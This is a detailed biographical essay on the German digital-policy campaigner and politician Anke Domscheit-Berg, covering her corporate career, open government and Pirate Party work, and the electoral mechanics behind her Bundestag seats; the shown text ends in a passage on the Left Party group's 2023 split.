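# Anke Domscheit-Berg: from the tech industry and the Pirate Party to the Bundestag

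## Education and corporate career, 1987 to 2011

Anke Domscheit-Berg (born 17 February 1968) is a German politician, author and campaigner who works on digital policy. She spent about eleven years as a management consultant at Accenture and McKinsey and three at Microsoft Germany, and became self-employed in 2011. She belonged to the Greens and then to the Pirate Party, a small party that activists had started in 2006 around internet freedom and transparency. She sat in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, from October 2017 to March 2025, having entered on the list of the socialist Left Party. She also joined the OECD's network of parliamentarians, and the OECD lists her subjects as the future of work, digital education, privacy, open government and how to link the digital revolution to a social one.

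### How candidates reach the Bundestag

Entering "on the list" is one of two routes into the Bundestag, because Germans cast two votes. With the constituency vote they choose a person to represent their district, and the candidate with the most votes wins. With the list vote they choose a party's state list, the ranked list of candidates that the party draws up in each federal state. The list votes determine each party's share of the seats, so a party with a tenth of them gets roughly a tenth of the Bundestag. Any districts its candidates have won count towards that share, and the party fills the remaining seats from its state lists, starting at the top. If a party's votes in Brandenburg earn it two seats and none of its candidates there has won a district, the first two people on its Brandenburg list become members. A candidate can therefore lose the district badly and still enter the Bundestag,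 and the internal party vote on the order of the list may matter more to that candidate than the election campaign does.

A party needs at least 5% of the list votes nationwide to receive any list seats. A party that wins three or more districts is exempt and gets its full proportional share. In 2023 the Bundestag tightened the rules for district winners, who now take up a seat only if their party has enough list votes. Domscheit-Berg's candidacies in 2013, 2017 and 2021 all came before that change.

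### Textile art, the Stasi and a second degree

Domscheit-Berg grew up in Müncheberg, a small town in Brandenburg, then part of East Germany. The fullest dated account of her early years is *Anke Domscheit-Berg*, her profile in Zeitzeugenbüro's directory of witnesses to recent German history. She passed the Abitur, the university entrance examination, in 1986 and worked for a time in a craft cooperative in Frankfurt an der Oder. From 1987 to 1991 she studied textile art at the Technical School of Applied Arts in Schneeberg, Saxony. According to a book of portraits of women in technology from Germany's development ministry (BMZ, 2019), the state wanted her to become a computer scientist. She recalls that it kept her from studying the subject she most wanted.

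She dates her politics to those student years. In the Zeitzeugenbüro profile she describes protesting against the treatment of her best friend in a prison in Halle, complaining to the postal ministry about the ban on the magazine *Sputnik*, and typing leaflets at night on her grandfather's typewriter. Some of her letters arrived already open, others never came, and someone searched her room. In September 1989, she writes, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, tried to blackmail her into cooperating. She was frightened but refused, and so lost permission for a three-month study trip to Paris that she had won in a French competition. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, and she moved to West Berlin that weekend. Her course dates run to 1991, so the move evidently did not end her studies. She says that because she has lived through such methods, she is now "an active campaigner against state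 surveillance". She wrote this account long afterwards, when she was already campaigning, though she also kept a diary that autumn. DW's *Talking Germany* introduced her similarly in 2015, as someone who grew up in a surveillance state and learned from the fall of the Wall that people have power.

The end of East Germany also upset her career plans. She had meant to become a freelance artist, according to London Speaker Bureau's agency biography, *Anke Domscheit-Berg*, but an art degree now looked like a poor way to earn a living. She told BMZ that she went to a western job centre and asked what to study so that she would never be unemployed. She eventually settled on international business. To save for this second degree, she first worked for the travel agency Ameropa in Frankfurt am Main from 1991 to 1993, though some biographies give three years rather than two.

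From 1993 she studied at the International Business School in Bad Homburg, near Frankfurt, focusing on political economy, international economic relations and Spanish. In 1996 she received a Bachelor of Arts in International Business Administration and a master's degree from Northumbria University in Newcastle, England. London Speaker Bureau lists the master's as a Master of European Business Administration, while other biographies list it as a Master of Business Administration (MBA).

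Newcastle mattered more for her side job in the university's computer laboratory than for the master's itself. Few people owned a computer then, and the job gave her long hours on the early internet. "That was like a second fall of the Wall," she told BMZ. In her own account, this is the earliest point at which her two themes, computers and political freedom, come together, although she was again looking back more than twenty years later.

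### Accenture and McKinsey

Domscheit-Berg joined Accenture, then called Andersen Consulting, in 1997 and worked there as a business consultant and business development manager until 2005. From 2006 to 2008 she was a project manager in McKinsey's Business Technology Office, which advised clients on information technology. Heaven (2010), in *PEP-NET Summit Keynote Speaker*, introduced her to a conference on online citizen participation as someone who had advised large public-sector clients on their IT strategies. Such strategies determine which systems an authority will buy or build, in what order, and how much it will depend on particular suppliers. Her later inquiries in the Bundestag about Microsoft and federal software concerned the kind of decisions she had once advised on.

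She had a son in 2000, while she was at Accenture, and being both a mother and a manager drew her into women's networks. In 2018 she told the photographer and interviewer Herlinde Koelbl, in *ZEITmagazin*, about a boss who warned her that her child would become antisocial if it went to kindergarten. She had grown up in East Germany, where mothers normally had jobs, and she thought this was nonsense. She called her immunity to such remarks her "East German Teflon". But she still felt pressure to prove that she could work as hard as managers who had no children or had a wife at home. One employer, which she did not name, refused to let her cut her extreme hours during a later pregnancy, and she eventually resigned.

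At McKinsey the subject became part of her paid work. She led the study "A Wake Up Call for Female Leadership in Europe", which McKinsey presented to some 900 women in senior positions at the 2007 Global Summit of Women in Berlin. London Speaker Bureau describes it as McKinsey's first study of the economic value that women in leadership bring to companies, while elsewhere it is described as an analysis of the career prospects of women managers. It may have dealt with both.

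McKinsey published a second report on the subject that year, with a clearer main result. *Women Matter* (Desvaux, Devillard-Hoellinger and Baumgarten, 2007) reported that the companies with the strongest representation of women on their boards or in top management also performed best. Some biographers credit Domscheit-Berg with work on this report as well. She is not one of its three named authors but may still have contributed, since consultants often work on such reports without a byline. The result is a correlation, so women in senior posts may improve a company's performance, but successful companies may also find it easier to recruit and promote women, or a third factor, such as industry, may explain both.

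### The boardroom quota and the Berlin Women's Prize

The uncertainty about which way the causation runs matters to a company deciding whom to promote for the sake of profit, but not to a legislator who thinks it unfair that men hold nearly all the powerful posts. Domscheit-Berg was by then asking for legislation. GlobeWomen's *Anke Domscheit-Berg* lists her as a founding member of FidAR. The group, whose full name is *Frauen in die Aufsichtsräte* ("women onto supervisory boards"), campaigns for a legal quota. Large German companies have a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers. A quota on the supervisory board therefore changes who picks the executives but does not restrict whom the board can pick.

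In 2009 she argued in the Berlin newspaper *Die Tageszeitung* for such a quota and for an equality law covering private firms. She wrote that the financial crisis had given the demand for more women in management new weight and a different meaning. The timing made her argument more persuasive, but a banking collapse under mostly male boards is weak evidence of what mixed boards would have done. In 2015, four years after she left corporate employment, the Bundestag passed a 30% quota for the supervisory boards of large listed companies.

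In 2010 she received the Berlin Women's Prize, which the Senate, the city's government, awards each year to a Berlin woman for outstanding work towards the emancipation of the sexes. The prize is mainly an honour. Adlershof's *Berlin hat den Frauenpreis* (2008), a call for nominations for the 2009 award, gives the prize money as €2,500. The Senate cited her years of work building women's networks and promoting equality in business. Harald Wolf, the senator responsible for economics, technology and women, credited her with bringing the Global Summit of Women to Berlin in 2007, with participants from almost 90 countries. If he is right, she contributed to the McKinsey study and also helped bring to Berlin the summit where the firm presented it.

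### Microsoft Germany

The Senate called her a "manager and lobbyist for women" while she was working at Microsoft Germany, which she had joined in 2008. Some biographers also describe her job there as that of a lobbyist, in the ordinary sense. Sources differ on her title. Zeitzeugenbüro and GlobeWomen give it as Director of Government Relations, while Heaven, writing when she held the post, called her Leader for Innovative Government Programs. London Speaker Bureau treats the two as one position that she held until 2011. This is probably right, since no source gives a date for a change from one to the other.

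Government relations staff represent a company's interests to ministries, parliaments and public authorities. According to Microsoft Germany's entry in the Bundestag lobby register (2026), a political team at its Berlin office holds talks with the Chancellery, the federal ministries, and members and staff of the Bundestag, acting only on Microsoft's behalf. This is lobbying by any usual definition, and a director of government relations can expect to be called a lobbyist. The entry is not evidence of what Domscheit-Berg herself did, because Germany's compulsory register began only in 2022, more than ten years after she had left the company.

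The innovative government programmes were closer to consulting. Heaven described her as a trusted adviser on electronic government to the chief information officers of public bodies at every level of the German state. London Speaker Bureau lists her specialities as open government and the use of Web 2.0 (websites where users contribute content as well as read it) in public administration. Both texts promote her as a speaker, so "trusted" deserves some caution. The list of subjects is easier to believe because it fits her public work at the time, including the first German Government 2.0 Camp in 2009.

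Advice of this kind was also tied to Microsoft's business. In the year she joined, AWV (2008), a German association concerned with efficient administration, published an interview in which a Microsoft representative described the company's work with Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute in Berlin. The partners built electronic government applications on several platforms, including Microsoft's, and studied how well systems from different makers worked together. The results were meant for public-sector decision-makers, who were existing or potential Microsoft customers. An adviser who helped them imagine a more modern administration might be entirely sincere and still be helping her employer sell software. "Lobbyist" therefore describes the first half of her double title exactly and the second half loosely, though not unfairly.

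### Leaving the company

Domscheit-Berg left Microsoft in 2011. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a national daily, ran a portrait of her by Varinia Bernau with the headline "Mrs. Microsoft wagt den Absprung" (roughly "Mrs Microsoft dares to make the leap"). Her later remarks to Herlinde Koelbl about work and money may suggest a motive, though she did not give them as her reason for leaving. She told Koelbl that a journey to India had changed her life. She spent the Christmas holidays at the Barefoot College in Rajasthan, where the activist Bunker Roy trained women who could not read or write as solar technicians, and came away with a different idea of what makes people happy, which did not include a highly paid job. Heaven mentioned her blog about the visit in August 2010, so she went before leaving Microsoft. She also told Koelbl how much she had enjoyed the autonomy of self-employment, and described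 resigning from a job over her working hours, but did not name the employer. There is also little reason to attribute her departure to her marriage in 2010 to Daniel Berg, a former spokesperson for WikiLeaks, since she said that year that she saw no conflict between WikiLeaks and her job.

Domscheit-Berg founded two small consultancies in 2011 that took up the two causes she had pursued alongside her salaried work. She used fempower.me to show companies how to remove the barriers that keep women out of leadership, and opengov.me to help politicians and public administrations understand and practise open government, much as she had at Microsoft.

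## Open government, the Greens and the Pirate Party, 2009 to 2014

Open government means opening government data, decisions and procedures to public view and participation. In *Open Government Data Prinzipien und Beispiele* (2011), her slides for an app competition in Bremen, Domscheit-Berg divided it into transparency, collaboration and participation. Transparency meant access to raw public data and to decisions, the processes behind them and their consequences. Collaboration meant authorities working with each other and with outsiders, including crowdsourcing (asking a large number of people for help) in procurement and modernisation. Participation meant involving citizens in decisions through the internet.

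Open data, a part of open government, is public data that an authority releases in machine-readable form for anyone to reuse. It excludes personal and security-relevant data. Domscheit-Berg wanted authorities to publish such data online without licence restrictions.

An authority can put its existing services online without doing any of this. A builder who applies for a permit online instead of on paper saves a trip but learns nothing new about how the office works. Domscheit-Berg used this example in *It's a WikiLife*, The Berliner's autumn 2012 interview with her and her husband. She asked why she could not track an application like a parcel, and why people waited three weeks in one place and ten months in another.

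Suppose a city keeps a table of building permits with the district, application date and decision date for each. If it publishes the table as a scanned document and reserves all rights, residents can look up a figure, but anyone who wants to compare twelve districts over five years has to type in thousands of dates and might need permission to publish the result. If the city instead releases the table as a data file that anyone may copy and adapt, a programmer can work out the typical wait in each district within minutes. A newspaper can print the ranking, and an architect can build the waiting times into a planning tool and sell it. The city does not have to foresee any of these uses. Before releasing the file, it must remove names and perhaps exact addresses to protect the applicants, although this makes the table less useful.

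In the abstract of a conference speech, *Digital Democracy* (2012), Domscheit-Berg argued that open data supports participation as well as new services, because charts and maps help people understand complicated matters and voice an informed opinion. She knew that such opinions have no effect if nobody in government considers them. She told The Berliner about a February 2012 survey in which 96% of respondents wanted more say in political decisions and fewer than a third believed that decision-makers took citizens' views into account. She proposed that governments publish which suggestions they had adopted and why. She did not expect everyone to draft laws or budgets, and thought most people would do no more than rate an office with a click.

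### Camps, a round table and two firms

Domscheit-Berg started the Government 2.0 Camp in 2009, while she worked for Microsoft. The first took place on 28 August at the Hertie School of Governance in Berlin. The innovators' club of the German Association of Towns and Municipalities issued the invitations, with support from federal and state authorities, campaign groups, universities and companies. The camp was an "unconference", where participants propose and run the sessions. Feil (2010) explained in *The Government 2.0 Camp 2010 in Berlin* that the idea was to bring social media experts and activists together with people from public administration. The second camp followed on 30 September and 1 October 2010, and the organisers called the third, in 2011, the Open Government Camp.

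The Government 2.0 Netzwerk Deutschland, an association for people interested in the subject, grew out of the first camp. Domscheit-Berg co-founded it and wrote regularly for its blog. In 2010 the federal interior minister, Thomas de Maizière, held a series of round tables on internet policy and invited her to the third, on electronic government. There, according to Heaven, she pressed for a German open government initiative. Germany had nothing comparable to the national data catalogue that Britain had opened that January.

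On 18 August 2010 the federal government adopted a programme for a "networked and transparent administration", which AWV cited as evidence that open government had arrived in Germany. It came only a few months after the round table, so officials had probably begun work on it before then. Domscheit-Berg was also one of several experts who pressed the minister. She can claim some credit for making the idea familiar to officials, but it would be hard to show that she changed the programme. A federal data portal, GovData, followed in 2013.

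In Berlin she joined a campaign for the city to release its data. She sat on the jury of Apps4Berlin, a competition for programs built on public data, and in 2011 on that of the European Union's Open Data Challenge. Such competitions give officials working examples of what outsiders can do with government data, which may persuade them more easily than arguments from principle.

Zeitzeugenbüro lists the work of her firms opengov.me and fempower.me as talks, workshops, training courses, articles, interviews and debates. The Bremen slides, which carry her opengov.me address, are an example of this work. Her courses for women managers also covered posture. She told The Berliner that advertisements often show women leaning on something or balancing on one leg, and that she taught managers to stand firmly on both feet.

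### WikiLeaks and Microsoft

During her last years at Microsoft, Domscheit-Berg also defended the aims of WikiLeaks, her husband's former organisation, which publishes secret documents that insiders pass to it. In a 2010 radio interview she welcomed its work towards transparent governments, but urged people who publish secret documents to act conscientiously and responsibly. She saw no conflict of interest with her job because, in her view, Microsoft and WikiLeaks were both concerned with transparency.

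This shows at most that her convictions were consistent with each other. A conflict of interest concerns duties, and arises when someone owes loyalty to one party and has a reason to favour another. Two years later she distinguished her two causes in an interview with The Berliner, calling open government "top-down" and leaking "bottom-up": either governments publish their information or somebody else does it for them. The goal may be the same, but under open government officials choose what to release, and a leak takes that choice away.

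Those officials were Microsoft's customers, and advising them was part of her job. An official who told her about a weak computer system or an unannounced purchase might reasonably have wondered who else would hear of it. There is no sign that she passed anything on. Her marriage and opinions were public, so the people she dealt with could judge the risk for themselves, which made the conflict of interest less dangerous but did not remove it.

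Her answer also did not address the transparency of companies. Microsoft could support the release of government data without revealing anything about its own dealings with ministries. By 2012, a year after she left Microsoft, she wanted a lobby register and a public calendar for members of parliament, so that voters could see whom they met. Such rules would expose the kind of meeting that a government relations department arranges. Later, in the Bundestag, she asked the government about its lobbying contacts with SAP and Microsoft, according to the computer magazine *c't*. Her aims were therefore compatible, as she claimed, but her position in 2010 was more awkward than she admitted.

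Her husband's project, OpenLeaks, was a practical counterpart to her call for responsible publication. He began it after falling out with WikiLeaks' founder, Julian Assange. He told The Berliner that OpenLeaks would supply the technology but not publish documents itself. Newspapers and campaign groups would receive the documents, check them and explain them to readers.

### "Surveillance 2.0"

DW's *Anke und Daniel Domscheit-Berg, Internet Activists* (2014) introduced the couple as campaigners for transparency and against state surveillance. The two demands are compatible if the state must be open to its citizens but citizens may keep their lives private. Anke Domscheit-Berg did not want total exposure even for politicians, and told The Berliner that she had no wish to broadcast every meeting. Civil servants are a harder case because they are both state employees and private individuals.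 She thought the public should rate them, since they provide a service and are paid from taxes, and noted that consultants like her were rated every six months. But a consultant's rating normally stays inside the firm, and a named clerk with a bad public score might feel watched rather than accountable.

Her 2014 book *Mauern einreißen!* ("Tear down walls!") combined gender justice, the fall of the Berlin Wall and what a modern democracy can learn from East Germany about civil rights. According to Zeitzeugenbüro, she called the new danger "surveillance 2.0", meaning the digital successor to the methods she had known in East Germany. The timing helped her, because in 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the American intelligence service NSA, had revealed how much of the world's communication the agency collected.

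The comparison with the Stasi rests on what a state can do with knowledge about a person. An intelligence service that stores messages in bulk could find material for blackmail on far more people than the Stasi could by opening letters. The comparison is weaker on how the state uses that knowledge. Germany in 2014 had independent courts, a free press and an opposition, and Domscheit-Berg could attack surveillance before a large readership without losing a trip to Paris. But stored data may outlast the government that collected it, and she has good reason to take that risk seriously, having seen one state collapse within weeks.

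### From the Greens to the Pirates

At this time Domscheit-Berg was a member of the Greens in the Berlin district of Mitte. In May 2012 she and her husband joined the Pirate Party, which was near the height of its success. According to the Otto Brenner Stiftung (2013), a trade union foundation, the Pirates had promised transparency, grassroots democracy and a different style of politics, and entered four state parliaments in 2011 and 2012. They expected to enter the Bundestag next.

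The reasons she gave The Berliner were mostly about how politics works. Members of the Bundestag then had to declare outside income only in broad bands, so voters could not tell whether someone in the top band had received €7,100 or €3 million. Pirate members would publish the full amounts. She also objected to the custom of voting as a party bloc. She said she believed in representative democracy but wanted members to form different coalitions on different issues. She did not say how a government would then find a dependable majority for its budget, and the need for one is the usual defence of party discipline.

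The obvious objection to the move was that few Pirates were women. Domscheit-Berg put their share at 10% to 15%. Many Pirates called themselves "post-gender", meaning that gender should no longer matter, but she thought most of them had come to see this as a distant ideal. Some told her that if the lack of women was all that bothered her, she should join and attract others, and she agreed. The left-wing weekly Jungle World wrote that the party had taken a long time to distance itself from even its supporters' crudest sexism.

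The chance to run for the Bundestag may also have attracted her to the Pirates. The Berliner described the couple's new house in Fürstenberg, north of Berlin, as the headquarters for her possible candidacy. In October 2012, five months after she joined, the Brandenburg Pirates gave her second place on their state list.

### Two candidacies without a seat

In the federal election of September 2013 the Pirates won 2.2% of the list votes, far below the 5% they needed. Domscheit-Berg also stood in the constituency of Oberhavel – Havelland II and lost. It is doubtful that her second place on the Brandenburg list would have won her a seat even if the party had just reached 5%. The party would then have had about 35 seats nationwide, probably including one from Brandenburg, which has about 3% of Germany's population. A second Brandenburg seat would have required perhaps 6% or 7% nationally. Wittich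 (2014) recalled in *Absprung vom sinkenden Schiff* that the party had polled steadily at around 7% in late 2011, so second place had looked much better then.

The result was barely better than the 2.0% of 2009, although Snowden's revelations had kept one of the party's main issues in the headlines for weeks. Wittich suspected that the party's many internal scandals had put voters off. Domscheit-Berg had become chair of the Brandenburg party in August, too late to change much before the election, and held the post until July 2014.

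The Pirates put her third on their national list for the European election of May 2014. The Federal Constitutional Court had abolished the 3% threshold for European elections that February, so a party could win one of Germany's 96 seats with roughly 1% of the vote. The Pirates won about 1.4% and one seat, which went to Felix Reda at the top of the list. The encyclopaedia article *Pirate Party Germany* gives Reda's term as 2014 to 2019. The party would have needed about twice as many votes for Domscheit-Berg to win a seat.

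### How the Pirates reached decisions

In January 2014, as state chair, Domscheit-Berg explained the party's methods to the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International. Her slides, *Innerparteiliche Willensbildung transparent und anders organisieren* (2014), begin by criticising other parties, where, she argued, committees draft the main motions in back rooms, delegates vote on them, and sponsors turn the conference into a trade fair. In the Pirate Party, any member could start a motion, alone or in a group, without the support of a local branch.

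Members usually wrote the first draft in a "pad", an online document that several people can edit at once. Pads were quick and needed no technical skill, but long texts became confusing and vandals sometimes damaged them. Members then discussed the draft on mailing lists or through Mumble, a program for group voice calls over the internet. Mumble worked well for talks by experts, even with several hundred listeners, but a discussion among many people needed a moderator and a lot of time. A "time elite" of members with hours to spare for long messages dominated the mailing lists. Most lists had no moderator because members saw moderation as censorship, and the rudeness drove constructive people away. Domscheit-Berg preferred Wiki-Arguments, a site where members voted on short arguments for and against a motion. Somebody with ten minutes could read the best arguments there, but the site had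 no good way of handling rival motions.

Members could test support for a motion by entering it in Liquid Feedback, the party's best-known software. Other members suggested improvements there, proposed alternatives and voted. They could also delegate their votes. If Anna delegates her vote on science policy to Ben, and Ben delegates his to Clara, Clara votes with the weight of three people. Anna can withdraw the delegation at any time or vote herself. This "liquid democracy" let members without expertise lend their votes to somebody they trusted. But chains of delegation produced "super-delegates" with enormous weight, whom lobbyists could target. Domscheit-Berg added that the system was hard to understand, could not hold a secret ballot and might admit people with several accounts. Too few members took part, probably because the results were not binding.

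The party normally made binding decisions at its conference, where every member could attend and vote. After the proposers presented a motion and answered questions, supporters and opponents queued at separate microphones. Five from each side spoke, and members then voted on whether to continue. Every speaker received a mark on their conference papers, and people with fewer marks moved ahead in the queue. The party broadcast the proceedings and published the recordings. The system was fair to those who attended, but travel took time and money, members from the host region could sway the vote, and many motions never came up. A conference cost about €100,000 even with volunteer labour.

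The many procedures also led to disputes among members. Wittich (2013), in *Alternative für Piraten*, described a formal complaint that the May 2013 conference was invalid, partly because nobody had officially opened it.

The Pirates elected people to party posts and candidate lists in person and by secret ballot, after public questioning that they called "grilling". The party could not simply move these elections online. Domscheit-Berg pointed to the Federal Constitutional Court's 2009 ruling on voting machines, under which citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge. Few people can check software this way, and a secret ballot makes the problem worse because nobody can look up afterwards how each person voted.

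The Pirates were working on several remedies. In Rhineland-Palatinate, five members who lived near one another could set up a ballot box, and the party had held four votes this way since 2013. At national level, a conference had approved the *Basisentscheid*, a ballot of members between conferences. Five supporters could submit a motion, which needed support from 10% of the participants in its subject area, and at least 50 people, to go to a vote. A simple majority decided, and members could not delegate their votes. They voted online under a pseudonym, or by ballot box if 5% of them asked for secrecy. Domscheit-Berg called the party a "test laboratory" for democracy in a digital society. She concluded that it was largely transparent and unusually democratic, but lacked an effective way for large numbers of people to take part from where they lived.

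### Did transparency harm the party?

The sociologist Stefan Kühl argued in *Die Tücken der Transparenz* (Kühl, 2017) that the Pirates' problem was that outsiders could see too much, whereas Domscheit-Berg thought that too few members could take part. When Kühl made this argument, the party had just lost its last seats in a state parliament.

Kühl's best evidence comes from a study by Leopold Ringel of the Pirate members of North Rhine-Westphalia's parliament, who broadcast their group meetings. They still needed to discuss quarrels and half-formed plans in private, so they set up closed mailing lists, used hand signals on camera to steer sensitive discussions, and classed awkward subjects as data protection matters. Openness had left their private discussions better hidden, and ordinary members noticed the gap between principle and practice. Kühl also held that grassroots democracy weakens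 a party's leaders and leaves journalists to choose who speaks for it. Journalists favoured whatever was most entertaining, so one member's tweets about burst condoms and boredom in parliament received more attention than the party's bills on freedom of information. Finally, Kühl argued that airing disputes in public makes them worse. He repeated an anecdote that the only regular viewers of the broadcasts were interns at local newspapers, who were waiting for a row.

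Kühl concluded that the Pirates could have won more transparency from the state only by allowing very little within the party. That goes further than his evidence. He noted that almost every new party in Germany fails and that only the Greens had lasted, so the Pirates might well have declined even if they had met in private. He also remarked that the right-wing AfD was unable to keep its own battles private. The AfD entered the Bundestag a few months later with more than 12% of the vote, so public quarrels evidently do not ruin every party. Much of the damage to the Pirates came from Twitter, where Wittich recorded insults, threats and character assassination on both sides, and no rule about open meetings required this behaviour.

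Domscheit-Berg and Kühl may each be right about a different part of the problem. Better voting software would have helped members who could not travel, but it would not have given the parliamentary group a place to discuss unfinished ideas. Closed meetings would have provided one, but they would have left the "time elite" in charge of the mailing lists.

### Leaving the Pirates

By 2014 the members disagreed about what the party was for. A social-liberal wing wanted a small state and less bureaucracy, while the left wanted a broad programme that included asylum reform. At a special conference in Halle in late June, the left expected to lose and decided to found a "Progressive Platform". Berlin Pirates spoke openly about using it to split the party. New members of the platform needed somebody to vouch for them, and although the party was devoted to transparency, Wittich reported that nobody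 outside knew what went on in the platform's closed section.

Domscheit-Berg gave up the state chair in July and left the party in September. She announced her departure in a blog post titled "Der letzte Tropfen war zu viel. Tschüss, Piratenpartei." ("The last drop was too much. Bye, Pirate Party."), which suggests a long series of grievances rather than a single dispute. Several other well-known members left at about the same time. Joachim Paul, a Pirate member of North Rhine-Westphalia's parliament, named Christopher Lauer, Anne Helm and Oliver Höfinghoff alongside her. Helm and Höfinghoff belonged to the left of the Berlin party, and through departures like theirs the Pirates lost much of the wing that had wanted them to be more than an internet party.

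## Winning, holding and giving up a Bundestag seat, 2014 to 2025

Domscheit-Berg did not run for office for three years after leaving the Pirates, and made her living mainly from writing and talks. In 2015 she published a second book, *Ein bisschen gleich ist nicht genug!* ("A bit equal is not enough!"), about how far Germany still was from equality between women and men. In 2016 she returned to business, founding ViaEuropa Deutschland with her husband and the Swedish internet entrepreneur Jonas Birgersson. The company promoted locally built fibre-optic networks, and she became its managing director.

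### Fibre networks and a job in parliament

At that time Deutsche Telekom was speeding up its copper telephone lines with vectoring, a technique that cancels interference between neighbouring wires. In *Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch zum Thema Digitalisierung auf kommunaler Ebene*, her written answers to the Bundestag's digital committee, Domscheit-Berg (2016) called this a waste of public money because vectored copper would never carry a gigabit per second. Fibre would, but it made up only 1.4% of German broadband connections, and in Europe only Greece had a lower share.

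Her model was Sweden, where more than two thirds of municipalities own a fibre network. The town lays the cable, and internet providers compete on a neutral online marketplace to sell services over it. Customers can usually cancel at any time. The town earns back its investment over the years by keeping a large part of each household's basic fee. It can also open its own online services to every home, including those that pay no provider. Domscheit-Berg wanted German municipalities and cooperatives to build such networks, and she wanted the federal government to immediately stop subsidising vectoring. Sweden had started early, as she noted, so a German town that began in 2016 would have waited a long time for similar returns.

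Her company stood to gain if the committee took this advice, but she answered openly as its managing director, so members could take that into account. She also argued that the internet had become critical infrastructure and that it was dangerous to leave it to corporations and private interests. This political argument did not depend on the company, and it is close to the Left Party's general view of public services.

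She complained that the committee, which she would join little more than a year later, had given her only four working days to answer its long questionnaire. In 2017 she stepped down from ViaEuropa's management, and from June to October she worked part-time as a research assistant to Petra Sitte, a Left Party member of the Bundestag. She was already a candidate when she took the job, which gave her experience of a member's office before she had one of her own.

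### Standing for a party without joining it

German electoral law lets a party nominate people who belong to no party, but not members of another party, so the Left Party could nominate Domscheit-Berg only after she had left the Pirates. The party's members, or delegates they have elected, decide the order of a state list by secret ballot. A candidate who is not a party member may introduce herself and stand, but cannot vote.

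The Left Party had a tradition of nominating non-members. Its forerunner, the PDS, had put the novelist Stefan Heym and other non-members on its "open lists" in 1994. The PDS had grown out of East Germany's ruling party and needed to show that people without that past would stand for it. In 2017 the Left Party gained a well-known campaigner who had worked in the software industry and had once refused to cooperate with the Stasi, a combination few people from its own branches could have offered voters.

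Domscheit-Berg gained a realistic chance of a seat with the Left Party. In 2013, when she ran for the Pirates, they won 2.2% of the vote nationwide, while the Left Party won 22.4% of the list votes in Brandenburg. She also got a promising place on the Left Party's list without having spent years in local branches, and did not have to commit to the whole party programme.

The party takes the larger risk in such a bargain. Under Germany's constitution, members of the Bundestag follow their conscience and nobody can give them binding instructions. The seat belongs to the person, so a party cannot take it back after a quarrel, and it cannot expel somebody who never joined. It can only refuse her a good place on the next list, though this is a serious threat to an outsider with few old friends among the delegates.

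### The seat of 2017

Domscheit-Berg stood in the constituency around Brandenburg an der Havel, in the west of the state. When the local press first reported her plan, she seemed set to challenge the foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who held the district for the Social Democrats (SPD). Steinmeier then became federal president and did not stand. Dietlind Tiemann of the Christian Democrats (CDU), whom the Amtsblatt für Brandenburg (2017), the state's official gazette, lists as the town's mayor, won the district on 24 September.

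Tiemann and Domscheit-Berg each held third place on their party's state list. Tiemann had won the district, so only Domscheit-Berg needed her list place to enter the Bundestag. Wikipedia's *Politics of Brandenburg* gives the Left Party 17.2% of the state's list votes that year, which earned it four seats. The party had won no district in Brandenburg, so all four seats went to candidates on its list, including Domscheit-Berg. She took her seat when the new Bundestag first met, on 24 October 2017.

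### Beating the party leader in 2021

In the 2021 election, Domscheit-Berg was second on the Left Party's Brandenburg list. Stadt Zehdenick's *Stimmzettel für die Wahl zum Deutschen Bundestag* (2021), an official sample ballot, shows her between Christian Görke in first place and Anja Mayer in third. Some accounts say that she won the "top female position", which is also correct. The party reserves one of the first two places on a list for a woman, and every odd-numbered place after that. Because Görke was first, second was the highest place a woman could hold.

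The party decided the order on 24 April 2021. Domscheit-Berg, who was still not a member, beat Mayer, one of the state party's two leaders, to second place. She announced only afterwards that she was joining the Left Party. She explained that joining earlier might have given the false impression that she was doing it to help her candidacy.

This explanation is believable. She was running against a sitting leader, and party membership would probably have won over some voters, so she may have given up an advantage by waiting. The explanation also clarifies the order of events, which short biographies tend to blur. She was not a party member when she was elected in 2017 or when she won her list place in April 2021, but she had joined by the election that September.

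The party meeting's vote in April in effect decided whether Domscheit-Berg or Mayer would sit in the Bundestag. The Left Party's share of the list votes in Brandenburg fell by half to 8.5%, and it won only two seats there, which went to Görke and Domscheit-Berg.

For the 2021 election, Domscheit-Berg returned to the constituency of Oberhavel – Havelland II, north-west of Berlin, where she had stood for the Pirates in 2013. She received 15,501 of the 192,738 valid constituency votes, or 8%, according to Landkreis Oberhavel's *Bekanntmachung des endgültigen Wahlergebnisses zur Bundestagswahl am 26. September 2021* (2021). Ariane Fäscher of the SPD won with 50,697.

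### Three districts and 39 seats

Second place was enough for Domscheit-Berg only because three of her colleagues won districts elsewhere. The Left Party took 4.89% of the list votes nationwide, according to Wikipedia's *Results of the 2021 German federal election*, and missed the 5% threshold by about 50,000 votes out of 46 million. But Gregor Gysi and Gesine Lötzsch won districts in Berlin, and Sören Pellmann won one in Leipzig. Under the three-seat rule, those wins exempted the party from the threshold, so it received 39 seats. With two district winners, it would have received only two seats, and Domscheit-Berg would have lost hers.

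The party won 5.3% of the seats, slightly more than its share of the votes. More than 8% of voters had chosen small parties that won no seats, and seats are divided only among the parties that enter the Bundestag.

Gysi won 35.4% of the constituency votes in his district, while his party won only 16% of the list votes there, according to the Bundeswahlleiterin, Germany's federal returning officer. Most of his voters wanted Gysi himself, and many of them gave their list vote to another party. They still helped put 36 other Left Party members into parliament, including Domscheit-Berg from Brandenburg, whom most of them had probably never thought about. His result seems to weaken the usual defence of the rule, which is that a party able to win several districts clearly matters to voters somewhere, even if it has little national support.

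But without the three-seat exception, more than two million votes for the Left Party would have had almost no effect on the distribution of seats. The Bundestag abolished the exception in its 2023 reform. In July 2024 the Federal Constitutional Court found the 5% threshold too restrictive without any such exception, and kept the three-seat rule in force until the Bundestag passed a replacement.

### From parliamentary group to recognised group

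A parliamentary group (*Fraktion*) normally needs 5% of all members. In a Bundestag of 736 that meant 37, so the Left Party, with 39, could lose only two and keep its group. It lost eleven in October 2023, when Thomas Lutze, a member from Saarland, joined the SPD, and Sahra Wagenknecht, the Left Party's best-known politician and a former leader of the parliamentary group, left with nine other members to found her own party. She had fought with the leadership for years over migration and, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, over sanctions and arms deliveries. The parliamentary group voted to dissolve itself, effective 6 December, and more than a hundred employees faced losing their jobs.

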